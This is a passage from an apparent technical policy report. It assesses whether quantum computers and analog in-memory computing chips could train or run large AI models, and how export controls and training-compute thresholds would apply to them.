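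*The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026) offers a more hopeful argument. A quantum computer can run any classical neural network if a programmer first rewrites it in reversible steps. The programmer could then add quantum gates and train the network further, and the result should be no worse than the original. This is sound in principle, but the rewritten network needs more qubits than the original had bits of storage. For a trillion 16-bit parameters, that means over 16 trillion reliable qubits. Tomašev and colleagues call the approach too resource-intensive for near-future machines.

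### Benchmarks against ordinary models

Published comparisons give a flattering picture of quantum models. Bowles and colleagues reviewed 55 papers that used the word "outperform" and found that about 40% reported a quantum model beating a classical one, while only three reported the opposite. They show that selective publication alone could produce this imbalance. In their example, classical models score 0.65 on average, and quantum models score 0.55 with somewhat more variation. If 100 researchers each try 20 quantum models and publish only the best, the published quantum average is 0.74.

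To reduce this bias in their own study, they chose the models by a fixed procedure. They collected 3,500 papers, kept the 561 with at least 30 citations, and narrowed these to 29 that proposed a suitable classifier. They drew a random sample of 15 and could implement 11, which gave them 12 quantum models. They tested these on 160 small datasets from six types of task, all of which involved sorting items into two classes. They simulated the circuits without noise, on up to 18 qubits, and searched systematically for each model's best settings. The classical models for comparison were standard versions of a small neural network, a support vector machine and a convolutional network (a type designed for images).

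Bowles and colleagues compared three families of quantum models with classical ones, and the classical model came first in each. Against circuits trained by gradient descent, a small neural network won four of seven benchmarks, and a hybrid with classical neural networks before and after its quantum circuit won the other three. Circuits without entanglement, which a classical computer can simulate at any size, often did as well as the entangled ones or better, so the quantum models mostly hadn't needed quantum effects to learn what they did.

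These tests can't show what a circuit with thousands of qubits would do, and the quantum models might suit other kinds of data, but they didn't catch up as the tasks became harder. The researchers worked at Xanadu, a quantum computing company, so they had little reason to play down the technology. The only images from an established collection were handwritten digits. For most models, the researchers had to shrink each image from 784 pixels to at most 20 numbers, which is far from how developers now model images.

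*Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result after testing seven pairs of quantum and classical models, including some that learn by trial and error. The quantum models did no better than the classical ones in overall prediction, stability or training time, although Yu and colleagues see some promise in them for filtering noise and avoiding false alarms.

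### Google's generative experiment

*Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2025), from Google's quantum group, reports the strongest positive result for a trained quantum model. The study used a generative model, which learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data. In the main experiment, the data were bit strings, and the model had to learn how the probability of each output string depends on an input string.

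Huang and colleagues avoided barren plateaus by using circuits that a classical computer can train piece by piece. This also helps with false optima. They proved that training the whole circuit at once creates exponentially many of them, even for a task as simple as swapping nearby qubits. The trained circuit runs on a quantum processor because no known classical method can efficiently draw samples from a large enough version.

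Huang and colleagues ran the model on up to 68 qubits, in circuits 12 steps deep. The largest of these is exactly equivalent, mathematically, to a shallow circuit with 816 qubits (68 × 12). The quantum model did better than transformers and decision trees given the same data, but a specialised classical simulation might still be able to handle circuits of this size. To study circuits beyond the reach of classical simulation, the team reinterpreted data from an earlier 67-qubit experiment, equivalent to a shallow circuit with 34,304 qubits. They estimate that about a million samples would be enough to learn such a circuit, and that the noisy quantum processor would outperform a leading supercomputer even if the supercomputer ran for 18,000 years.

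This is good evidence that a quantum model can be both trainable and hard to imitate. But the training data came from a circuit of the same type as the model, with settings the researchers had chosen in advance, so the model started with exactly the right assumptions about its data, unlike a transformer. Nobody has shown that text or photographs follow patterns of this kind. Huang and colleagues suggest, as a possible next step, making such models handle integers and floating-point numbers so that they fit real data better. Tomašev and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the experiment, write that a "substantial gap" to practical applications remains.

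The model was trained on classical computers and needed quantum hardware only to run, so a regulatory threshold on training compute could count its training in the normal way.

### Language models on a few qubits

Several groups have tried using quantum models for language. *Trainable Quantum-Native Language Models* (Göğüş, 2026) describes a model that reads *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* one character at a time, keeps its memory in a quantum state and takes the probabilities of the next character directly from a measurement. The first version did worse than a copy that was given only the latest character. Ordinary quantum gates are reversible, so the model could rearrange old information but not erase what it no longer needed. Göğüş then added a trainable step that discards information, which helped.

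The best version of Göğüş's model has four qubits and 655,360 parameters. On average, it is as uncertain about the next character as if it were choosing among nine equally likely ones. With a simple table of how often each character follows the previous three, that number falls to between four and five. Göğüş trained the model entirely in simulation, then used it to generate text on a 156-qubit IBM chip. The hardware run confirms that the method works on a real device, but Göğüş claims no computational advantage.

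Other attempts are just as small. *Entanglement as Memory* used 16 training sequences. *Training-Free Quantum Generative Paradigm via Local Parent Hamiltonians* (2026) generates three-letter English words with 21 qubits. *Wave Is All You Need* (2026) trained a simulated eight-qubit model on 23,520 tokens of Tang dynasty poetry, and training its two circuits took 270 hours. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example trains on nearly a billion times as many tokens.

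### Quantum data and classical data

The strongest proofs of a quantum advantage in learning concern quantum data, meaning quantum states, such as those from a sensor, that reach the computer unmeasured. A quantum computer can process several of these states together, or measure them in a way that suits the question. A classical computer receives only the results of earlier measurements, and no amount of computing power can recover the information those measurements destroyed.

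*Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (Danaci, Patel and colleagues, 2026) examines how well such an advantage holds up on imperfect hardware. In the task, each quantum state encodes a pattern of plus and minus signs, one for every string of bits. The learner must name a pair of strings related by a fixed rule and say whether their signs match. A quantum learner can work out the rule from labelled examples, then measure each new state to compare the two signs directly. A learner that has to measure first, without knowing the rule, needs vastly more copies of the state. In simulations with realistic noise, the gap was clear at 30 to 40 qubits, where the measure-first approach would take months or years to match the quantum learner. Danaci and colleagues call the task contrived, but the advantage doesn't depend on a shortage of classical computing power.

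Text and images are classical data, and a GPU can read every bit of them, so these proofs don't apply. But the memory saving that Zhao and colleagues proved does hold for classical data. Tomašev and colleagues speculate that a module of fewer than 300 logical qubits could record everything that ever passes through a language model, though a user could make only a limited number of queries, and only of certain kinds.

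They expect the earliest practical benefit to come instead from using a quantum computer to calculate the properties of molecules or materials and training a classical model on the results. That model would be trained on GPUs, and its training would count towards the thresholds, but the quantum computer's gates would not.

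## Quantum machines, their speed, and the export rules on them

A quantum algorithm may need fewer steps than an algorithm run on a GPU and still take longer, because each step on a quantum computer is much slower. The steps can also fail, so current machines can only run short programs.

### Machines in late 2026

A program that applies *d* layers of gates to *n* qubits has about *n* × *d* chances to go wrong, so the error rate per operation has to be well below 1/(*n* × *d*). Physical qubits typically fail once in a few hundred to a few thousand two-qubit gates. To run longer programs, developers combine physical qubits into logical qubits, and the machine repeatedly compares the physical qubits within each logical qubit to find and undo errors.

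Superconducting qubits are tiny electrical circuits that work only near absolute zero. Google researchers recently ran an experiment on up to 105 of them, according to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026). *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) describes a machine cooled to near absolute zero that used 70 logical qubits for a calculation that would take ordinary supercomputers years. Samuel Jaques, who charts progress in quantum hardware, says classical computers can efficiently simulate up to about 40 qubits, so 70 is well beyond that.

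Trapped-ion machines use charged atoms held in place by electric fields. The company Quantinuum launched its Helios processor in 2025 with 98 physical qubits. Hughes (2026), in *A new record in quantum error correction*, reports that Helios has since reached a failure rate of 0.0005%. If that rate applied to every logical operation, a program could run about 200,000 operations before the first expected failure. Ivezic (2026), in *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios*, adds that each step up to a larger version of the error-correcting code cut logical errors about 12-fold on average. If the improvement continued, seven more steps would bring the rate to about 10⁻¹³, but each would need more physical qubits.

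Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase have also run HHL, the quantum algorithm for linear equations, on logical qubits. According to Quantum.world, their largest experiment ran an optimisation algorithm on 12 logical qubits made from 97 physical ones. The researchers protected parts of the circuit against errors but did not show that the whole computation was fault-tolerant.

Neutral-atom machines hold uncharged atoms with laser light. The company Infleqtion encoded 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms, but its code detects errors without correcting them, so the operator has to discard any run with an error (Ivezic, 2026, *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*). If 1% of the remaining runs fail at each layer of gates, about 37% survive 100 layers, but only 0.004% survive 1,000.

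Ivezic considers speed the main constraint on Helios now. In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020) estimated that an error-corrected Toffoli gate would take about 170 microseconds on superconducting hardware and 17 milliseconds on trapped ions. This gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and serves as a logical AND. An ordinary chip performs a comparable operation in well under a nanosecond.

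The quantum computers that developers plan to build would run programs far shorter than an AI training run. In 2025, IBM announced a machine for 2029 with 200 logical qubits that would run 100 million gates, and another for 2033 or later with 2,000 logical qubits that would run a billion. Quantinuum also plans a fully fault-tolerant machine for 2029. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) predicts broad practical advantages, in fields such as chemistry and cryptography, from programs of 10⁹ to 10¹² operations. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example needs at least 2.1 × 10¹³ steps to read the training text and write out the parameters. A developer could split training into many shorter programs, but a speedup like Grover's builds up only within a single uninterrupted program.

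### When a quadratic speedup breaks even

Suppose a quantum algorithm solves a problem in *M* steps and a classical algorithm needs *M*². This is the quadratic speedup that Grover's search offers. If a quantum step takes *t_q* and a classical step takes *t_c*, the run times are:

- quantum: *M* × *t_q*
- classical: *M*² × *t_c*

The two are equal when *M* = *t_q* / *t_c*. Putting this back into the quantum run time gives the break-even time:

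*T* = *t_q*² / *t_c*

The classical computer is faster on any problem that the quantum computer solves in less time than *T*. If a quantum step takes 1 millisecond and a classical step takes 1 nanosecond, *M* is a million and *T* is 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

But this compares the quantum computer with a single classical processor. Most problems with a quadratic speedup, such as searches, are easy to divide among many processors. Using a million processors cuts the classical run time by a factor of a million and raises the break-even time to 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years.

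An operator could also split a search among several quantum computers, but this speeds it up less than splitting it among classical ones. If 100 quantum computers each search a hundredth of a list, the search takes a tenth of the time instead of a hundredth. An operator would need a million quantum computers to bring the break-even time back down to 1,000 seconds.

Larger speedups change the result dramatically. If the classical algorithm needs *M*³ or *M*⁴ steps, the same step times give:

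| Speedup | Break-even against one processor | Break-even against a million processors |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1,000 seconds | 32 years |
| Cubic | 1 second | 1,000 seconds |
| Quartic | 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds |

Babbush and colleagues applied this method to more realistic step times. In their most favourable case, a quantum step uses only 100 Toffoli gates and takes 17 milliseconds, while a classical step takes 33 nanoseconds. A quadratic speedup then breaks even with one processor core after 2.4 hours, and with 3,000 cores after about a year. They point out that the quantum computer would probably need thousands of classical cores anyway to process its error-correction data.

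Babbush and colleagues also examined simulated annealing, an optimisation method that makes random changes to a solution and gradually becomes stricter about accepting those that make it worse. For a problem with 512 variables, the quantum step takes 440 milliseconds and the classical step takes 7 nanoseconds. The break-even time is 320 days against one core and 880 years against a thousand. With a quartic speedup, it would be 4.9 hours even against a million cores, but they don't expect such a speedup for this problem.

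### A future quantum computer against one GPU

Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, compared a quantum computer that might exist in the coming decades with a chip like Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020. They assumed that the quantum computer would have 10,000 logical qubits and a gate time of 10 microseconds, and that it could apply gates to all its qubits at once and between any two of them. No known error-correction method allows all of this without a slowdown.

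They worked out its arithmetic speed from the time and qubits needed to multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers. Multiplying only the significant digits takes 200 gate cycles, or 2 milliseconds, and occupies about 474 logical qubits, most of which prepare the special states that Toffoli gates consume. The machine therefore has room for 21 multipliers, which perform about 10,500 multiplications per second in total. The GPU performs 195 trillion per second, nearly 19 billion times as many.

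| | GPU | Future quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating-point operations per second | 195 trillion | 10,500 |
| 32-bit integer operations per second | 9.75 trillion | 830 |
| Input and output, bits per second | 10 trillion | 1 billion |

The last row assumes the quantum computer needs only one gate to read or write each bit. At a billion bits per second, it takes about 4.4 hours to read a trillion 16-bit parameters once, compared with 1.6 seconds for the GPU. One pass would be tolerable, but a quantum search has to read its data again at every step. Hoefler and colleagues conclude that quantum computers will suit problems that need a lot of computation on little data.

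They then asked how much arithmetic each step could contain if the quantum computer had to break even within about two weeks with a specialised classical chip that has as many transistors as the A100. A quadratic speedup allows only 0.2 floating-point multiplications per step, a cubic speedup 45,800, and a quartic speedup 2.8 million. Even the quartic figure is far below the trillion multiplications that a trillion-parameter model performs per token.

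Suppose a quantum search is used to train a small network with a million parameters, and each step of the search runs one input through the network. On the figures in the table, a step takes the quantum computer about 95 seconds and the GPU about 5 nanoseconds. By the formula *t_q*² / *t_c*, a quantum computer with a quadratic speedup would break even with one GPU after about 56,000 years.

Hoefler and colleagues list many current approaches to training machine learning models among the likely dead ends for quantum computing. Their comparison assumes that a classical chip can do most of the arithmetic within a step in parallel. If each operation had to wait for the previous one, the GPU would lose most of its advantage, and a quantum computer could match it within two weeks of computing when each step has a few thousand operations. They call this case extremely unrealistic, and it hardly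 describes neural networks, which developers run on GPUs because large matrix multiplications can be done in parallel.

### Would better error correction change the result?

Error correction has improved since both of these papers, and because the break-even time depends on the square of the quantum step time, a machine that is ten times faster breaks even a hundred times sooner. Babbush and colleagues calculated what this would do for simulated annealing against a thousand classical cores:

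| Toffoli gate speed | Break-even time |
|---|---|
| 170 microseconds per gate | 880 years |
| 10 times faster | 8.8 years |
| 100 times faster | 32 days |
| 1,000 times faster | 7.7 hours |

A thousandfold gain would therefore make some quadratic speedups practical, although Babbush and colleagues thought such a gain would probably require a major breakthrough. Faster classical processing alone can't provide it, because the machine still has to measure its qubits between operations.

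Lower error rates also help with speed, but only indirectly, by reducing the required code distance, a measure of how many simultaneous errors the code can withstand. The estimate of 170 microseconds per gate comes from multiplying 5.5 rounds of error checks by a code distance of about 30, at 1 microsecond per round. If better qubits reduced the required distance to 10, a gate would take 55 microseconds and the break-even time would fall about ninefold, from 880 years to roughly 90. The recent progress on Helios, a trapped-ion machine, is in error rates, and trapped-ion gates start out about 100 times slower than superconducting ones.

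A thousandfold gain would cut the million-parameter neural network's break-even time against one GPU from 56,000 years to about 20 days. Against 10,000 GPUs, it would still take more than 500 years to break even, and developers already train models a million times larger on clusters of at least that size. Later advances therefore weaken the general claim that quadratic speedups are useless, but they don't weaken the conclusion about training large models.

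Estimates of the size of quantum computer needed to break encryption have fallen quickly, but much of the reduction comes from using fewer qubits for longer, which doesn't help quantum computers compete with GPUs on speed. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million noisy qubits could break RSA encryption with 2,048-bit keys in eight hours. In 2025, Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million noisy qubits running for less than a week.

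Shor's algorithm, a quantum method for code-breaking, factors a number exponentially faster than known classical methods. It needs only that number as input, and anyone can check the result by multiplying the factors. Neural network training lacks these advantages, so a government might need to worry about quantum code-breaking long before quantum training.

### The export controls of 2024

Governments already restrict exports of quantum computers, for reasons that have little to do with AI. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added quantum computers to the US control list as entry 4A906, along with related equipment. Exporters need a licence for every destination. By default, officials refuse applications for countries such as China and Russia and approve those for close partners.

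The entry counts physical qubits and measures the average error of the C-NOT gate, which flips one qubit if another is 1. The more qubits a machine has, the higher the error rate at which it still needs a licence:

| Physical qubits | Controlled if the C-NOT error is at most |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
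| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | any error rate |

A qubit counts only if the machine can fully control it, connect it and use it for computation. The entry also covers qubit chips and control devices specially designed for such machines. It includes optical quantum computers, which create their qubits while they run and then discard them, so the export control doesn't require a machine to have permanent qubits.

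Related entries restrict equipment and materials for building quantum computers. They cover powerful refrigerators that hold temperatures of 0.1 kelvin or below, control chips that work at 4.5 kelvin or below, and amplifiers for very weak signals. They also cover machines for testing quantum chips at low temperatures, and silicon and germanium enriched in certain isotopes. These controls mainly affect superconducting and semiconductor qubits. Trapped-ion and neutral-atom machines rely more on lasers and vacuum chambers, so the refrigerator limits affect them less.

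The same rule removed 3A001.a.9, the entry that read only "neural network integrated circuits", because 3A090 now covers AI chips. Officials can no longer use that entry to control an analog chip, so the unclear wording of 3A090 matters more.

### Matching rules and objections

Spain, France, Britain and Canada had already adopted controls that begin at 34 qubits, and Japan introduced its own at about the same time as the United States. The US rule has an exception for exports to countries with equivalent controls. These governments acted individually because every member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, including Russia, must agree before an item is added to its list. The European Union added quantum computers to its common control list in 2025.

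The number 34 puzzled many researchers when the first countries adopted it. Simulating 34 qubits in full takes about 17 billion amplitudes, which fit in the memory of a single large server. The weakest machines that need a licence can therefore do nothing that a classical computer can't. The Bureau of Industry and Security defends the thresholds as a sign of engineering skill. In its view, a small machine with excellent qubits may be easier to scale up than a larger one with poor qubits, so neither the number of qubits nor their quality is enough on its own. That is a reasonable defence of a rule meant to slow a rival's progress, but it doesn't explain why the line is at 34 rather than 30 or 40.

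The steps in the table also produce odd results. At its launch, Helios had 98 qubits and an average two-qubit error of about 0.08%. On those figures, it would not have needed a licence under the computer thresholds, because its error was above the 0.01% limit for machines of its size. It would have needed one if it had two more qubits of the same quality.

In Europe, recent complaints have been more about procedure. The industry association QuIC has asked for faster licensing and a general permit covering exports to South Korea, according to Ivezic (2026) in *Quantum Export Controls*. Ivezic notes that the association's paper contains no data on how long licences take.

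The US thresholds appear to have changed little. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) corrected errors in the rule that December. Its November 2026 rule on remote access is about advanced semiconductors, and the bureau doesn't mention quantum computers in its summary.

### Would the rules cover a quantum computer for AI?

A quantum computer powerful enough to train large models would almost certainly need an export licence. Hoefler and colleagues' calculation uses roughly 1,900 physical qubits per logical qubit, so their machine of 10,000 logical qubits would have about 19 million physical ones. That is nearly 10,000 times the number at which 4A906 applies regardless of error rate. The entry doesn't depend on floating-point operations or TPP, so it avoids the gaps in definition and counting that affect analog chips.

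Smaller machines might be useful for special tasks. Zhao and colleagues' memory-saving algorithms used fewer than 60 logical qubits in simulations. At Quantinuum's ratio of about eight physical qubits to one logical qubit, 60 logical qubits would require 480 physical ones, and the export-control entry would cover the machine if its C-NOT error were at most 0.3%. Infleqtion's more compact code would need only 160 atoms for 60 logical qubits, and the error limit would then be 0.1%. A machine with an error just above that limit would not be covered, but its code could only detect errors without correcting them, so it could run only short programs.

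The clearest gap in 4A906 is that it explicitly excludes quantum annealers. These machines slowly change the forces between qubits so that the system settles into a low-energy state, which represents a good solution to an optimisation problem. Researchers have also used them to draw random samples for machine learning models. An annealer can have thousands of qubits without falling under 4A906, although there is no evidence that one could train a large language model.

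Export controls also restrict only who can obtain a machine. An American company could use an American quantum computer without a licence under 4A906, and a Chinese company might be able to rent time on one, since the new rule on remote access targets data centres with advanced semiconductors. If either company trained a model this way, the gates would not count towards the European or Californian training thresholds, so officials might have no record of the model.

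## Analog electronic chips that compute inside memory

Engineers have already run neural networks on analog electronic chips. A GPU has to fetch the network's weights from memory before it can multiply by them, and moving a number now often takes more energy than calculating with it. In analog in-memory computing, the memory cells that store the weights also do the multiplying.

### From weights to currents

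The basic circuit is a crossbar, a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing. The conductance of a cell, which is how easily it lets current through, represents one weight. The small table from the start of this report, with the rows (2, 0.5, 1) and (1, 3, −1) and the input (4, 2, 1), would run as follows:

1. Before first use, the operator programs the weights into the cells. If a weight of 1 corresponds to 10 microsiemens, the first row becomes 20, 5 and 10 microsiemens.
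2. Digital-to-analog converters turn the inputs into voltages of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 volts, one on each input wire.
3. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is its voltage times its conductance. The three cells pass 8, 1 and 1 microamps.
4. The cells share an output wire. By Kirchhoff's current law, their currents add up on it, to 10 microamps.
5. An analog-to-digital converter measures this current and returns the number 10.

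The second row uses the same voltages at the same time. A conductance can't be negative, so the chip stores the weight of −1 in a cell on a separate wire and subtracts that wire's current from the rest, giving 4 + 6 − 1 = 9 microamps.

Because all cells work at once, an array of 512 × 512 weights performs 262,144 multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) in a single step. The tables of weights in a language model are larger than that, so designers spread them over many arrays and add the partial results digitally. Digital circuits usually handle the non-linear steps between layers too.

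### Where the energy goes

*An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) reports the measured power use of an IBM chip. Its arrays alone peaked at 20 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W). A complete system would reach 6.94 TOPS/W, counting the estimated power use of digital circuits that the chip lacked. That is 0.05 picojoules per operation for the arrays and 0.14 for the system, so nearly two thirds of the system's energy is beyond what the arrays would need at peak efficiency. Most of this extra energy is due to moving data between arrays and to arrays being only partly filled.

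An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 2.8 TOPS/W at its 8-bit peak. The analog system is about 2.5 times as efficient, or more in practice, since GPUs rarely reach their peak, even though IBM used an older 14-nanometre process. That gain is useful but far smaller than the factors of thousands in some headlines.

Converters take up much of the remaining budget in many designs, and they need far more time, power or chip area as precision rises. Each extra bit doubles the number of levels a converter must distinguish, from 16 at 4 bits to 256 at 8 bits and 65,536 at 16 bits. IBM's chip encodes a number as the length of a pulse, in steps of one nanosecond, so an 8-bit input takes up to 255 nanoseconds. The same method would need about 4 microseconds at 12 bits and about 66 at 16 bits. Designers can build faster converters, but these have other drawbacks. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel,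 Chalas and colleagues, 2025) describes the power and chip area needed for analog precision as growing exponentially.

Neural networks can often run at low precision. *Phase change memory based hardware accelerators for deep neural networks* estimates that most networks need around 4 bits. But Ambrogio and colleagues' speech model lost too much accuracy when they stored all its weights with fewer than 5.4 bits.

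### Noise, drift and wear

A digital memory cell can tolerate small disturbances because it only has to distinguish 0 from 1, but in an analog cell every disturbance changes the weight. Büchel and colleagues list several sources of error. Programming leaves a small error in each conductance, even though the chip repeatedly checks and corrects the cell while writing it. Readings of the same cell vary from one moment to the next. In some materials the conductance falls over days or weeks, which engineers call drift. Voltage also drops along the wires, so cells far from the edge of an array receive less than they should.

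Calibration can correct errors that are the same every time, but not random ones. Developers usually handle random errors by training the network on GPUs with artificial noise, so that it learns to tolerate the noise in the analog chip.

The other weakness is that writing to most of these memory cells takes far longer and uses more energy than reading them, and the cells wear out after a limited number of writes. Ambrogio and colleagues conclude that the operator must program every weight before the chip starts work and not change any afterward. *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)*, a review of one common type of cell, likewise describes ordinary network layers as programmed once and only read for the lifetime of the model.

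### A limit on whole-system gains

Even a perfect crossbar speeds up only the part of the work that it takes over. Suppose matrix multiplication accounts for a share *p* of the running time and an analog chip makes it *s* times faster. By a formula known as Amdahl's law, the whole system speeds up by:

1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p* ÷ *s*)

If *p* is 90%, the remaining 10% still takes as long as before, so even free multiplication gives at most a tenfold speedup.

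| Speedup of multiplication | Whole system if *p* = 90% | Whole system if *p* = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 50 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 91 times |
| unlimited | 10 times | 100 times |

The same formula applies to energy, but it hardly limited IBM's speech system, where the arrays performed 325 operations for each digital one and the digital part added only about 2% to the energy. Language models are harder because their attention layers multiply numbers computed from the current text by each other. Those numbers don't exist before the user types, so the operator can't program them into the arrays in advance.

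### Networks on phase-change chips

IBM's chips use phase-change memory, which is made of a material that conducts well when crystalline and badly when glassy. Electrical pulses set the mix of the two states, which determines the conductance. Ambrogio and colleagues' chip has 35 million phase-change memory cells in 34 arrays. They used five of these chips for a speech-transcription model with 45 million weights, with about three cells per weight.

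These results were measured on real chips, but an ordinary computer handled the non-linear steps and one small layer that was especially sensitive to noise. The five chips did not run together. The researchers sent all 2,513 recordings through the first chip, saved the results and then fed them to the next. At best, the system got 9.3% of words wrong, compared with 7.5% for the original software. In a slightly less accurate set-up, more than a week of drift raised the error rate from 9.5% to 9.9%. The chips did no training, as the weights came from a published model that others had trained on digital hardware.

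In *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*, Mackin, Rasch and colleagues put a small language model on a single chip. The model's 12 layers all share the same 7.1 million analog weights, which saves space. Across seven language tasks, its average accuracy on the chip was 1.8% below that of the digital version. Again, the researchers only copied already trained weights onto the chip.

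Another IBM chip, Hermes, has about 16 million phase-change cells and reaches 63.1 TOPS at 9.76 TOPS/W, according to the review *Resistive Switching Devices for Neuromorphic Computing*. It has been used to caption photographs. If analog units count toward its export score, that score would be about 500 with 8-bit inputs, roughly a tenth of the main limit.

Start-ups such as Mythic and EnCharge AI have developed analog inference chips as commercial products, for devices like cameras and laptops.

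### Language models under simulated noise

For larger models, researchers have mostly simulated the chip. Büchel and colleagues, most of them at IBM, adapted two existing models: Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and a version of Llama 3.2 with about one billion. They had each model generate 20 billion tokens of text, then trained a copy to imitate the original on this text while adding random noise to the copy's weights. They also clipped unusually large weights so that the other weights could spread over the full range of conductances, where noise does less damage. Clipping helped more than the added noise, and the two together worked best.

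To test the result, they applied a mathematical model of the noise measured on the Hermes chip. No analog chip ran either model.

| Phi-3-mini | Average of nine tests | School mathematics test |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without noise | 70.0% | 79.9% |
| Original, with chip noise | 62.0% | 58.5% |
| Adapted, with chip noise | 66.2% | 71.4% |

On average, the adaptation recovers about half of the performance lost to noise. It recovers more than half in mathematics, where one wrong step can spoil an answer. The adaptation took 96 older Nvidia GPUs about 230 hours. That work would count toward a training threshold just as the original training of Phi-3-mini would.

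The adapted model also works well on digital chips when a developer rounds its weights to 4 bits, with an average score of 66.6%. Digital designers can therefore use the same technique to make their chips cheaper, and analog chips have to compete with those cheaper digital chips rather than with today's GPUs.

Li, Ferro and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters*, leave the weights in the analog arrays unchanged and train small additional modules to compensate for the errors, which avoids retraining the whole model. In a preprint of the same work, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 76.2% on a common-sense test in a simulation with phase-change noise but no drift, compared with 78.9% on digital hardware.

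Diffusion language models may suit analog chips better than most language models do. Most models write one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones, so an error caused by noise affects everything that follows. Diffusion models start from a masked text and fill it in over several rounds, so they can leave uncertain words until more of the context is clear. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Autoregression* that diffusion models tolerate 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise as models that write one token at a time. The evidence comes partly from measurements on a cluster of 16 analog chips with flash memory and partly from simulations calibrated on real silicon.

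### Attention in leaky memory

*Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) presents a circuit design for attention, the part of the model that fixed weights can't handle. In an attention layer, each token produces a key and a value, two short lists of numbers. The model compares the newest token with the keys of earlier tokens and uses the results to set how much each value contributes. A GPU must reload all the stored keys and values for each new token.

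Leroux and colleagues store them in gain cells instead, which hold a number as charge on a tiny capacitor. The chip can write a cell in 10 nanoseconds, and the cells withstand frequent rewriting. But the charge leaks away, with a time constant of 5 milliseconds in ordinary silicon, although cells made with other materials can hold it for seconds. The design avoids conventional analog-to-digital converters by passing pulses directly from one array to the next.

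The main result is that attention would run 100 times faster than on an H100 and use 70,000 times less energy. All the circuit figures come from simulations, which used a 28-nanometre process according to the team's 2024 preprint. The team used GPUs rather than the analog hardware to adapt two versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The larger adapted model averaged 51.7% on language tests, compared with 55.1% for the public version, but a purely digital model that the team trained itself did no better than the adapted one.

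The comparison also overstates the analog design's advantage. The simulated circuit takes 65 nanoseconds per token, so the H100 took about 6.5 microseconds. In that time the GPU performed some 3 million operations for the 12 attention units of one layer, about a two-thousandth of what it could do at its 16-bit peak. A data centre that serves many users at once uses much more of its GPUs' capacity.

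The efficiency gain applies only to attention. If attention used 30% of a model's energy, a circuit 100 times more efficient and one 70,000 times more efficient would both cut the total by about 30%. Within the circuit, digital control and routing use about two thirds of the energy, or 4 of the 6.1 nanojoules per token for each attention unit.

### Peking University's equation solver

In October 2025, Peking University (2025) publicised a chip that could, with future improvements, calculate 1,000 times faster than top digital processors such as the H100. The underlying paper, *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is about solving systems of linear equations (*Ax* = *b*), which the quantum algorithm HHL also addresses.

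The circuit feeds the outputs of a crossbar back to its inputs through amplifiers. Within about 120 nanoseconds, the voltages settle into a state where all the currents balance. These voltages are a rough solution, with an error of nearly 19% in one example. A second chip then multiplies the rough solution by *A* at high precision to measure how far the result is from *b*, and the first circuit solves for the correction. Each cycle adds about three bits of precision, so the solution reaches 24 bits after nine or ten cycles.

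The analog chip achieves high-precision multiplication by combining low-precision operations, which takes many times more work. Each memory cell has only eight levels, or 3 bits, so the researchers split one 12-bit number over four cells and fed in the other number one bit at a time. Three cycles on a 4 × 4 table of numbers took 288 analog multiplications of a table by a list.

The team measured all this on real chips from a commercial 40-nanometre process, for tables of up to 16 × 16 numbers. They used the solver to separate the signals of several mobile phones at a base station. They did not train a neural network, but they mention training as a possible use because some training methods solve such equations to choose better weight changes.

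The factor of 1,000 is a projection for 128 × 128 tables. It assumes larger arrays and faster amplifiers than the team has built, and it compares the solver with one core of an H100, which has more than 14,000. With the measured circuit speeds and the present method of dividing up large tables, Zuo and colleagues project a tenfold advantage over one core and three to five times better energy efficiency. Converters would take up most of the area.

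### How far this is from frontier models

*Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that earlier analog studies of large models went no higher than 1 to 3 billion parameters. The simulations with Llama have since reached 8 billion. Models with a trillion or more parameters exist, and China's draft export rule would apply from two trillion.

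| Experiment | Parameters | Analog part | A trillion is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM language model on one chip | 7.1 million | measured | 140,000 times |
| IBM speech model on five chips | 45 million | measured | 22,000 times |
| GPT-2 with gain-cell attention | 1.5 billion | simulated | 670 times |
| Phi-3-mini adapted to noise | 3.8 billion | simulated | 260 times |
| Llama 3.1 with added modules | 8 billion | simulated | 125 times |

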